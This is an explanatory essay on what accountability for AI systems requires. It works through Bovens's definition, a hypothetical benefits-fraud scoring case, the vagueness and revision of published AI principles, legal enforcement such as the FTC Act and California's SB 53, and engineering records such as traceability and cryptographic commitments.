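# Engineering practice, monitoring and principles as accountability for AI systems

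## What it means to be accountable for an AI system

Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one has to explain and justify what it did. The other can question and judge the explanation, and the first party may face consequences. The word began in bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of how European Union institutions answer for their conduct, Mark Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I made the property holders of England provide a count of what they owned. Today, citizens expect those in authority to account to them instead.

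The parties who might have to answer for an AI system are the developer, which builds it, and the deployer, which uses it on or for other people. Both often base their claim to be accountable on three activities: engineering practice (specifying, testing and documenting the system), monitoring (watching it in use through logs, alerts and incident reports) and principles (publishing statements of how they or their systems will behave). Whether these activities are enough depends on what the accountability relation requires.

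### A benefits case

In a hypothetical case, a regional benefits agency buys a model that scores housing-benefit claims for likely fraud. The vendor tested the model on several thousand closed cases and wrote up the results. The agency monitors the model with a weekly dashboard that shows the number of claims flagged and the share of flags that caseworkers confirm. Both the vendor and the agency have published AI principles that include fairness and human oversight.

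The model flags a claimant whose employer was changing payroll firms. Both firms filed the same month's wages, so her income appears to have doubled. A caseworker with sixty flags to clear that day confirms this one. The payments stop, a form letter gives "irregular income" as the reason, and the claimant falls behind on her rent, though she broke no rule. The dashboard counts her case as a success because the flag was confirmed.

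She might want a reason specific to her file, a person with the power to reverse the decision, the missing money plus compensation for the late fees, and some assurance that those who made the mistake will face consequences serious enough to get it fixed. It is harder to say who owes her any of this. The caseworker followed the procedure, and the agency relied on a tested product. The vendor sold a score but did not stop any payments itself, and each payroll firm filed the return it thought was required.

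### Bovens's definition and the five elements

Bovens's shortest definition of accountability is "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". His full definition has seven conditions, and a relationship must meet all of them to count as accountability.

Accountability requires an actor and a forum, which is Bovens's word for whoever the actor answers to, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must be obliged to come forward, whether by law, by informal expectation or by a commitment it made voluntarily. An actor who is free to offer any account it likes, or none, does not qualify. The actor must explain and justify its own conduct, rather than issue propaganda or general information for the public. In the case of AI, the agency would therefore have to justify stopping a person's rent money on the basis of a score and one hurried check, and a description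 of how the model computes scores would not do that.

The other three clauses say that the forum can ask questions, that it can pass judgement, and that the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about the last clause, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens keeps it because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone imposes one, separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still win redress for people. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. The clause is therefore fairly easy to meet. A tribunal's order to repay the claimant would count, and so would an ombudsman's report that embarrassed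 the agency into paying.

Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective. Consulting people before a decision is participation, which is valuable but distinct from accountability. By the same reasoning, testing a model before release is not yet accountability, though a forum may later ask about the tests. As Bovens acknowledges, actors who expect such questions tend to behave differently beforehand, and much of the practical value of accountability probably comes from this effect.

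He was writing about public bodies, so applying his definition to a software vendor calls for some caution. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021), a comparison of definitions for software engineers, repeats a warning from Lindberg's survey of the social-science literature that findings about one type of accountability may not hold for another. Still, the definition does not require the forum to be the actor's boss or client. Courts and professional tribunals count as forums even though they delegated nothing to the people who answer to them.

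Four elements come directly from the seven clauses: an actor, an account, a forum and a consequence. The fifth, a standard, is a small inference. Bovens does not list it, but nobody can judge conduct without something to judge it by, and he observes that different forums apply different criteria of responsible conduct. Kacianka reports that Lindberg explicitly requires a standard, since without an expectation to measure conduct against, there is nothing to evaluate or sanction.

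| Element | What has to exist | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person or organisation that has to answer | The agency, the vendor, or both |
| Standard | An expectation against which to judge conduct | Benefits law, the purchase contract, the published principles |
| Account | An explanation and justification of what the actor did | Why payments stopped on this file, and why the agency thought one quick check enough |
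| Forum | Someone in particular who can question and judge | A tribunal, an ombudsman, an audit office, perhaps the claimant |
| Consequence | Something the actor may lose or have to do | Back payment, a change to the system, a fine, a lost contract |

An arrangement that lacks any one of the five may be useful, but it is not accountability in this sense.

### Who answers to whom

Bovens's relation requires an actor and a forum but does not identify them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) turns the relation into four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances?

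The actor held accountable for an AI system may be whoever has the money to pay, the knowledge to explain or the relevant position in a hierarchy, such as a company officer or the public body that bought the system, even if that actor was not at fault. The actor may have to answer for injury and property damage, which the law already recognises, and for harms that it recognises less reliably, such as discrimination by automated systems and manipulation. Accountability is owed to the people harmed and to the lawyers, advocacy groups, journalists and regulators who speak or watch on their behalf. The circumstances determine what the actor owes in a given relationship, which might be an explanation, submission to judgement, or a reply to a challenge.

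In the benefits case, the most important question is whom the agency answers to. It may report every quarter to a minister who wants to know how much fraud it caught, and every year to auditors who want to know what the model cost. Both demand detailed answers and put real pressure on the agency, but neither asks about the claimant. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes the same pattern at the World Bank, which two political scientists, Grant and Keohane, found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders and critics were using different senses of "accountability". The philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls them agent accountability, which is owed to whoever delegated the power, and forensic accountability, which concerns wrongdoing under general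 moral and legal standards.

Cooper and colleagues find a place for the claimant by combining Bovens's account with moral philosophy. They argue that anyone to blame for a harm almost always belongs among the actors, and that anyone harmed through blameworthy action almost always belongs in the forum, with the power to demand explanations. This seems right, but the claimant's place in the forum then depends on someone having been at fault, and she needs the forum to find out whether anyone was. In practice, a law or contract has to give her standing before the question of blame is settled.

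### Four neighbouring ideas

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found that writers use "accountability" interchangeably with transparency, explainability or liability. Writers also confuse it with responsibility and answerability. The benefits case shows how these concepts differ.

Responsibility connects a person to a task or an outcome. Companies use role charts, called RACI charts, to separate it from accountability. As Kacianka describes them, several people can share responsibility for completing a task, but exactly one person is accountable and answers for it. The caseworker was responsible for checking the flag, but the director who set a quota of sixty a day may have to account for the result. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be accountable for something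 without being responsible for it. Lechterman notes that on one prominent view they can't, whereas the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum held that people can have to answer for what their subordinates, pets or machines did.

Liability is legal exposure, above all the duty to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* criticizes the habit of conflating liability with responsibility, because focusing only on who must compensate whom overlooks much else. If the agency's insurer pays the claimant on condition that she drops the matter, the liability has been met without anyone explaining anything.

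Transparency means making information available. Bovens considers it necessary but not sufficient for accountability, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the information. If the vendor published its entire test report online, that alone would not restart the claimant's payments.

Answerability is the concept closest to accountability. It is the duty to inform and explain, without the consequences that accountability adds. An agency meets this duty if it sends a claimant a full and honest letter agreeing that a duplicate payroll entry caused the model's error, even if it then changes nothing.

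### Two meanings of the word

Political scientists would find most of this familiar, but corporate privacy officers might not, because "accountability" has long been used differently in data protection and compliance work. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets policy standards, included an accountability principle in its 1980 privacy guidelines, under which whoever controls personal data should answer for the measures that put the other principles into effect. Canada's private-sector privacy statute begins its list of principles with a duty to develop and implement policies and practices for the same purpose.

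The fullest statement of this meaning is probably the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability* (2010). The Working Party, which advised the EU on data protection, proposed a legal duty for organisations to take appropriate and effective measures to comply with the law, and to demonstrate to the supervisory authority on request that they have done so. The measures might include written policies, a data protection officer, staff training, complaint handling, impact assessments and audits. The Working Party admitted that the English word "accountability" is hard to define and harder to translate, and said it would therefore focus on the measures rather than the concept.

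*Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024) treats an organisation as accountable if it has a programme for governing its AI and can show that programme to others. The report comes from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a policy group with ties to the law firm Hunton & Williams. CIPL staff interviewed 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Mastercard, and sorted their practices under seven headings: leadership, risk assessment, policies, transparency, training, monitoring, and response and enforcement. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of its principles for AI, takes a similar view. It holds that those who build and run AI systems should ensure that the systems function properly and should demonstrate this, for example by documenting key decisions or by allowing audits where justified.

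Charles Raab's *The Meaning of ‘Accountability’ in the Information Privacy Context* (2021) takes the opposite view. Raab criticizes the 2009 and 2010 drafts in which privacy professionals worked out the compliance meaning of accountability, because they wrote a great deal about conduct and almost nothing about the account. In one 17-page discussion paper, he counted the word "demonstrate" 19 times but found no explanation of what a demonstration would involve. The follow-up paper used the word 30 times in ten pages. The "Accountability" section of a 2002 Canadian government policy listed what officials must do but not what they must say about it, when, or to whom.

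Raab distinguishes three grades of giving an account. In the weakest, an organisation reports back. In a stronger one, the audience can interrogate the report and produce rival accounts. In the strongest, sanctions can follow if the organisation has given a bad account. The middle grade is the most interesting for AI because it depends on what the audience gets to see. A claimant who has only a score and a form letter would need to see the two payroll entries to offer a rival account, which she could then do in a sentence. The three grades rest on a distinction Raab takes from the political scientist Richard Mulgan, between having to account to someone else for one's actions and not having to.

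Whether testing, monitoring and published principles are sufficient for accountability depends partly on what "accountability" means. The agency comes close to being accountable in the compliance sense once it can produce its test report, dashboard and principles, but it is not accountable in the political sense because it has not yet answered to anyone.

Engineering practice, monitoring and principles are not enough for accountability in either meaning of the word. The Working Party wrote that an organisation could put measures in place, verify them and still do wrong, and that authorities must remain free to act against it. Organisations had to demonstrate their measures to a regulator, who could ask for evidence and proceed against those that failed to produce it. Tests, dashboards and principles do not create a forum with that power. CIPL's seven headings also include response to complaints,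 which the three activities do not cover. Practitioners still had a sensible reason to emphasise programmes, because the Working Party had found that legal principles often failed to turn into internal practice, and a programme that prevents a wrongful cut-off helps the claimant more than a hearing about it afterwards.

The political meaning of accountability does not automatically exclude a company's internal practices either. Bovens accepts obligations that actors impose on themselves, and he accepts a superior as a forum. A company review board that can question a product team and halt its release might therefore hold that team to account, although the company as a whole would still answer only to itself. Whether a given board has that power is a factual question that a definition cannot settle. The claimant's position is the same under both definitions, because somebody still has to work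 out who owes her what she lacks, whatever it is called.

### What accountability cannot supply

On Lechterman's account, the agency could meet the more demanding meaning in full, with a tribunal, hard questions and real penalties, and still be held to bad standards. The main job of accountability is to check conduct against standards that people have already settled, and no theory of accountability can determine what those standards ought to be. Officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime, for example, are in many respects highly accountable.

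The benefits version is less extreme and more likely. If the only settled standard is that the model should recover more money than it costs, the agency can give a complete and truthful account to a minister who has every power to punish it, and a claimant who is wrongly cut off will still be counted as part of an acceptable error rate. How many people an agency may wrongly cut off to catch one fraudster is a question for law and politics. Lechterman adds that when many standards compete, actors can pick the one that burdens them least.

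He does not conclude that accountability has to wait for moral agreement. People already agree about basic rights and obvious harms, and the accounts an organisation gives before standards are firm can help improve those standards. Most people would probably recognise that it is wrong to stop the rent money of someone who broke no rule, even without a settled theory of algorithmic fairness.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

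A standard also needs someone to step forward and answer under it. In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that computers were making this rarer. As Cooper and colleagues (Nissenbaum is one of them) retell the argument, it starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, on which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and did so through some faulty action. Accountable people step forward to answer for the harms for which they are to blame. Nissenbaum feared a growing number of harms for which nobody would, sometimes out of honest puzzlement and sometimes to avoid trouble. She named four barriers:

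- Many hands. So many people and firms contribute to a system that it is hard to trace a harm back to any one of them. The claimant's trail runs through two payroll firms, a vendor, the agency's managers and a caseworker.
- Bugs. Developers present errors as a natural hazard of software, for which no one is at fault. Every model gets some cases wrong, the vendor points out.
- The computer as scapegoat. People blame the machine, which cannot bear blame. "The system flagged you," the caseworker tells the claimant on the phone.
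- Ownership without liability. Firms own software and profit from it while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what it does. The agency's contract with the vendor has a clause of this kind.

Machine learning has made the second barrier harder to dismiss. Cooper and colleagues suggest that in 1996, calling an error a bug may have been an obvious excuse. But a system that learns statistical patterns from data will misclassify some cases, however careful its makers are. They imagine a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94 per cent, whose developers can attribute any wrong diagnosis to the expected 6 per cent error rate, even when negligence caused it. The first barrier has grown too, since developers now build on models and datasets that other firms supply.

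A few philosophers have defended the third possibility. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued, in work that Lechterman discusses, that an AI system can itself be accountable because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting the fraud model might protect the next claimant, but it would not help the current one pay rent. Cooper and colleagues reject talk of accountable algorithms because it moves the burden from the people who own and run a system to the technology. They attribute the four barriers to how firms produce software and institutions adopt it, the mystique around computers, and the economics of the industry, rather than to software itself.

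## Published principles as a standard of judgement

The principles that the benefits agency and its vendor have published could give an outsider a standard to judge them by, but publishing is only the first and easiest step. Someone must then make each principle specific enough to show whether a given piece of conduct meets it, and staff must apply that specific version when they decide a case. Finally, someone outside the organisation must compare the decision with the principle and judge whether it complied.

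### Two readings of fairness

Suppose the agency's published principle is "We treat all claimants fairly." To make this testable, the vendor sensibly decides that a flag should be equally reliable for everyone. In its test data, half of the flagged claimants with steady jobs had committed fraud, and so had half of the flagged claimants with irregular work. The model also catches half of the fraud in each group. The invented figures below assume that fraud is three times as common among people with irregular work.

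| | Steady jobs | Irregular work |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 600 |
| Claims the model flags | 200 | 600 |
| Correct flags | 100 | 300 |
| Honest claimants it flags | 100 of 9,800 (1.0%) | 300 of 9,400 (3.2%) |

The model meets the vendor's target exactly. But the bottom row of the same table shows that the model is about three times as likely to flag an honest person with irregular work as an honest person with a steady job. A welfare adviser who sees this will call it unfair, and can quote the same published line as the vendor.

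Better engineering will not settle this unless the model becomes perfect. Write *p* for the share of a group's claims that are fraudulent, *c* for the share of that fraud the model catches, and *v* for the share of its flags that are correct. The share of honest claimants whom the model flags is then

*c* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups and *v* is below 1, a difference in *p* forces a difference in the result. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in 2017, in work on scores that predict reoffending. The agency could avoid this difference by raising the score at which it flags people with irregular work, until the model flags only about 96 honest people in that group. It would then miss more of the group's fraud and treat two people with the same score differently because of how they earn a living, which many people would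 also call unfair.

The agency therefore complies with its principle on either reading, and the adviser cannot use the principle to show a breach. If the agency had promised to keep the rates in the bottom row within half a percentage point of each other, the adviser could ask for the figures and show that the agency had failed.

Neither reading is much help to the claimant whose wages two payroll firms filed twice. She complains that nobody asked her about the duplicate before stopping the money. Her complaint relies on a third idea of fairness, which concerns procedure rather than rates.

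### What the guidelines agree on

Published AI guidelines leave room for interpretation. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, most of them published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. On fairness, some documents discussed bias in data, others equal access to AI, and others a right to appeal or redress. The documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability, and the parties they named as responsible ranged from individual developers to "industry". Twenty-four were addressed to the issuer's own staff or members rather than to outsiders.

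*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a larger review, covers 200 documents from 37 countries and sorts their principles into 17 groups. The leading principles are much the same, with reliability and safety added, and the documents again disagree about what the principles mean. In an Internet Society paper, fairness means that AI provides social and economic opportunities for all. In a set of New Zealand principles, it means that AI systems do not cause unjust harm, a standard a company could meet without building anything.

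Corrêa and colleagues also found that 98 per cent of the documents offered non-binding guidance, while 4.5 per cent proposed binding rules (a document could do both). Even among government documents, only 18.7 per cent proposed binding rules. Just 2 per cent of the documents in the sample supplied practical tools for carrying out the principles. Nearly two-thirds of the sample dates from 2017 to 2019, so these figures describe the years before most AI legislation.

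Jobin and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear who should enforce ethical oversight, which principles should take priority, and how to resolve conflicts between them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, cite them for a stronger claim, a "near-universal absence of enforcement mechanisms". Even the milder finding is a problem for the adviser, who has to know where to take a complaint.

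Burnat and Davidson offer an economic model of why a firm might satisfy every visible requirement yet do little to prevent harm. A vendor in the model chooses how open to be to checking and how much effort to put into preventing harm. It is only as open as its customers' purchasing rules require, and its effort depends on how likely somebody is to gather evidence against it. In their worked example, the customer cannot easily switch supplier and no independent auditor exists. The vendor makes 0.23 units of effort, when 0.6 would eliminate the harm. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the example doesn't estimate how common such behaviour is, but it does show how sincere-looking paperwork can coexist with weak protection without anyone lying.

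### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Doctors have worked with quite general principles for decades, which counts against the view that vagueness is the problem with AI principles. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology at Oxford, compared the two fields in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). AI guidelines had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice), and their defenders found the similarity reassuring. Mittelstadt argued that the principles work in medicine because of what surrounds them, and that AI development lacked four of those things: common aims with a duty to put the client first, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Seven years later, some of these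 four points hold up better than others.

Doctors disagree about what health is, but their profession and the law expect them to start from the patient's interests. The developer of a fraud model has no equivalent of a patient. Mittelstadt pointed out that a company's main duty is to its shareholders, and that staff who put the public first may suffer for it personally. This has changed little. Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors weigh a public purpose against returns, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how they weigh the two. Developers do have a conscience. In a 2024 survey described in IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half of 421 developers had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. The benefits agency is in a somewhat better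 position than its vendor because, as Mittelstadt allows, public office may bring a commitment to public service.

Medicine's norms are also old, and scandal shaped them. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt mainly with professional conduct, and respect for patients' autonomy grew later. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Computing's codes remain short and general by comparison. When the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, revised its code in 2018, it replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles". An article in Communications of the ACM describes the code as aspirational guidance for thinking through varied situations rather than rigid rules. That may well suit a broad membership, but it also makes the code harder to use against a member.

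Methods have advanced more, though unevenly. Developers now write ethical instructions directly into the files that configure coding agents, the AI systems that write and edit software. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects and found statements matching one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles in 39.4 per cent of them. These are the concrete rules Mittelstadt wanted, but they are selective. The rules on accountability mostly require a human to approve the agent's actions, those on fairness mostly concern accessibility and translation into other languages, and the files chiefly mention developers and maintainers, rarely society at large. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the instructions may simply be good engineering under an ethical label, and nobody has yet tested whether the agents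 follow the instructions.

Practitioners still have particular trouble turning ethics requirements into design measures, according to a recent survey cited in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026). Standards bodies have published procedures for managing AI risk, but these help only practitioners who know about them.

The accountability gap has narrowed most. In 2019 Mittelstadt wrote that, outside areas such as data protection, AI developers faced nothing like malpractice law or a medical board. The EU's AI Act has since imposed documentation and risk-management duties on providers, and California has made some safety promises binding. Professional discipline has not developed in the same way. Developers generally need no licence, so expulsion from the ACM does not stop them working. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the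 police. The nearest current idea concerns companies rather than individuals. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body in September 2026, after Google DeepMind's chief executive proposed one modelled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers.

The comparison probably overstates medicine's record a little. Mittelstadt concedes that medicine's codes did not prevent all negligence and that its principles have not been an unqualified success. But patients usually have somewhere to take a complaint, which is enough to support the argument.

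### Does reading a code change decisions?

Principles might still do some good inside an organisation by changing what staff decide. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer and chose between two actions, or "unsure", in 11 short dilemmas. Many of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted online, about matters such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. The researchers told about half the participants, at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version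 with a link to the full text.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. Dropping the students who had barely looked at the material did not change that.

The experiment found no detectable difference in hypothetical choices between people who saw the ACM code and people who had only been told that the company cared about ethics. This does not prove that codes are useless, although people often cite it as proof. Only 78 people saw the code and 90 did not, and the researchers analysed students and professionals separately, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

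A more suggestive side finding concerns a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had chosen to write the cheating software, whereas some of the other students had (p = 0.013). Students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may also be more likely to refuse. But the finding is consistent with experience in medicine, where people learn norms from particular disasters.

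Other evidence suggests that a code's effect depends on the organisation around it. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, covering professions well beyond computing, that found no discernible effect on unethical behaviour from the mere existence of a code, but did find an effect from codes that organisations enforced and built into their culture. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers, the people who set priorities for a software team, and surveyed 303 more about generative AI. Leadership commitment and organisational principles were associated with more responsible practice, with some practices up to fourteen times as likely. A survey cannot rule out that careful companies both publish principles and hire careful managers. The managers saw their job as upholding standards that leaders had set, rather than judging right and wrong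 independently.

A code can be used to judge conduct even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. A court can apply a speed limit, for example, even if reading it makes nobody drive more slowly. The ACM experiment tested principles as guidance. Whether they work as a standard depends on whether an outsider can determine what a principle requires and hold the company to it.

### Who can rewrite the standard

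Holding a company to its published principles is difficult if the company can change them. Three of the best-known AI companies have changed theirs since the start of 2025.

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone-imagery project. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, the Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on goals including national security. The new text refers instead to human oversight, due diligence and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Employees, shareholders and human rights groups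 could object, and some employees did, but none of these groups had a right to be heard before Google removed the list.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied the company's safety measures to how dangerous its models might become. Early versions committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic said it dropped the commitment because a pause by one developer, while others continued, could leave the least careful companies setting the pace. This argument has some merit, but it applied equally in 2023. Under Anthropic's procedure, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the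 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. This provides some check, but it is internal to the company, and customers and the public can only comment.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept firm boundaries but retired much of the detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. This may be a better way to guide a capable system, but it makes the system harder for outsiders to assess, because anyone can check whether a model followed a formatting rule, while whether it showed enough care is a matter of judgement. Users and the businesses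 that build on the models can complain or switch to another provider.

Codes of conduct need revision, and doctors should not still be bound by the code of 1847. But the medical profession revises its codes through bodies outside any one hospital, whereas an AI company that writes, interprets and amends its own standard can always adjust it to fit what the company does. At a minimum, outsiders need a dated copy of each version, so that they can judge conduct in March by the text that applied in March. If the agency rewords its fairness principle after the claimant complains, her case should still be judged under the old wording.

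### Enforcing a published promise

A company's published promises can have legal consequences, even if critics dismiss them as public relations, because they are also statements to customers, whom companies may not deceive. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

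A company that breaks its public promises can face large financial penalties. In 2012 the FTC finalised a settlement with Facebook over charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the 2012 order. In a smaller case in 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when it was only 53 per cent accurate in testing.

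Workado's promise was specific enough to be false, but a company that declares itself committed to fairness has probably said nothing that a court could find untrue. Deception law also does little to stop a company from openly changing its promise for the future, as Google did. The claimant would have trouble using it because she bought nothing from the vendor, individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act (though many state consumer laws do let them sue), and the FTC polices businesses rather than benefits offices. The benefits agency might have a case if the vendor used a false accuracy figure to sell it the model.

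California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly addresses this by making the promise compulsory. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They may revise the framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

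The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so any deterrence probably comes more from the publicity of a lawsuit than from the fine. The law lists the topics a framework has to cover but lets developers define many of their own thresholds, so a cautious company takes on more legal exposure than a vague one. The law also defines catastrophic risk as roughly a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a wrongly stopped housing benefit falls far short of the definition.

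An early dispute under the act was over the wording of OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for a model with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to such models if they could also act autonomously over long periods. The attorney general, who alone could take the dispute to court, had announced no penalty under the act at that point and would not confirm or deny an investigation.

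## Engineering practice as evidence

Before a forum can judge a developer or deployer against any standard, it has to find out what they did. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary engineering work. If the claimant in the benefits case took her complaint to a tribunal, it might ask for:

- the specification, which states what the model should do, for which claims, and how much error is acceptable
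- test results, which show how far the model met the specification
- validation, which checks that the model works on the people the agency will use it on
- documentation of the design, the training data and the known weaknesses
- decision records, which tie each flag to a model version, the data it used and the person who approved it

The decision record would probably show what went wrong in her case, because it would contain two wage returns for the same month. The specification and test results would show whether anyone had thought about duplicate returns before the agency started using the model.

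In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2020) distinguishes two senses of correctness: whether a system follows its designers' rules, and whether those rules are right. If the specification required the model to flag any claimant whose recorded income doubled, the model was correct in the first sense when it flagged such a claimant. Engineers are good at testing whether a system follows its rules. Whether the rule was right depends on benefits law and on what the agency owes claimants, which engineers cannot settle alone.

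### Traceability

Kroll calls the property that connects these records traceability. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines it as requiring people to establish how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. A log entry that records the model's score of 0.91 for the claimant covers only how the system worked. A full trace would also show that the score came from a particular version of the model, which gave heavy weight to sudden rises in income because the vendor had trained it on closed cases where such rises often meant fraud. It would show that the agency bought the model to recover overpayments, and that a named director decided one quick check of each flag was enough.

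Kroll drew his requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, then matched them to engineers' existing tools. He found gaps between what traceability requires and what the tools can do. Some of the work needs no special tools, however. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, a guide for project teams, recommends that teams log who took part in choosing the data features for a model and why they chose them. It also tells teams to keep track of who is accountable at their suppliers.

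Because nobody can record everything, Kroll suggests working out what the overseer will need to know and designing the records around that. He does not ask for a complete record, just as we don't explain an official's decision by describing the official's neurons. The records must also be faithful and unaltered, and the overseer must be able to confirm both.

His main example is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a piece of software and its backup copy both crashed while converting a 64-bit number to 16 bits. The guidance software then treated bad data as a real deviation and steered the rocket so sharply that it began to break apart and self-destructed. The direct losses were about $370 million. The engineers had reused the crashed software from Ariane 4, and it was useful only before liftoff.

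An inquiry board traced all this to a design decision that nobody had fully analysed. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers could each have caught the error. The board spread responsibility among them, so no individual or team had to answer for the error directly. Kroll adds that the European Space Agency was certainly responsible as an organisation, and that engineering practices changed significantly afterwards. He thinks clearer lines of responsibility would probably have led someone to demand the extra simulation that would have exposed the fault.

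The explanations that some AI systems generate after each decision may be a poor substitute for a trace. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that such explanations can hide the people responsible. A system that appears to give reasons may seem to be to blame, and the person it decided about may seem to have had more control than they did. The argument draws on studies in which people blamed algorithms for harm, including one where people blamed AI systems making bail decisions about as much as human judges, but the paper does not directly test whether explanations increase blame. In the benefits case, for example, a letter saying "you were flagged because your income doubled" would be accurate but would leave out the director who decided that a doubled income and a quick check were enough to stop someone's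 rent money.

### Committing to a rule in advance

The agency keeps its own records, so the claimant may suspect that it changed the rule after she complained. The agency could remove the suspicion by publishing everything, but then fraudsters could learn how to avoid a flag, and other claimants would lose their privacy. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to check the agency without making its rule public. They aimed for what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation fixes its rules in advance and applies them consistently.

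The proposal relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. From any digital file, the agency can compute a short string, the commitment, and an opening key. Nobody can work out the contents of the file from the string, and the agency cannot later produce a different file that fits it. In the benefits case, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Before it scores any claims, the agency computes a commitment to its decision rule, including the model and the score at which it flags a claim. It publishes this commitment, A, somewhere with a reliable date, such as an official gazette.
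2. When it scores the claimant's file, it publishes a commitment to the data it used, B, and another to the result, C.
3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the result in C.
4. If she challenges the decision, a tribunal can order the agency to hand over the rule, the data and the opening keys, and can check that they match the published commitments.

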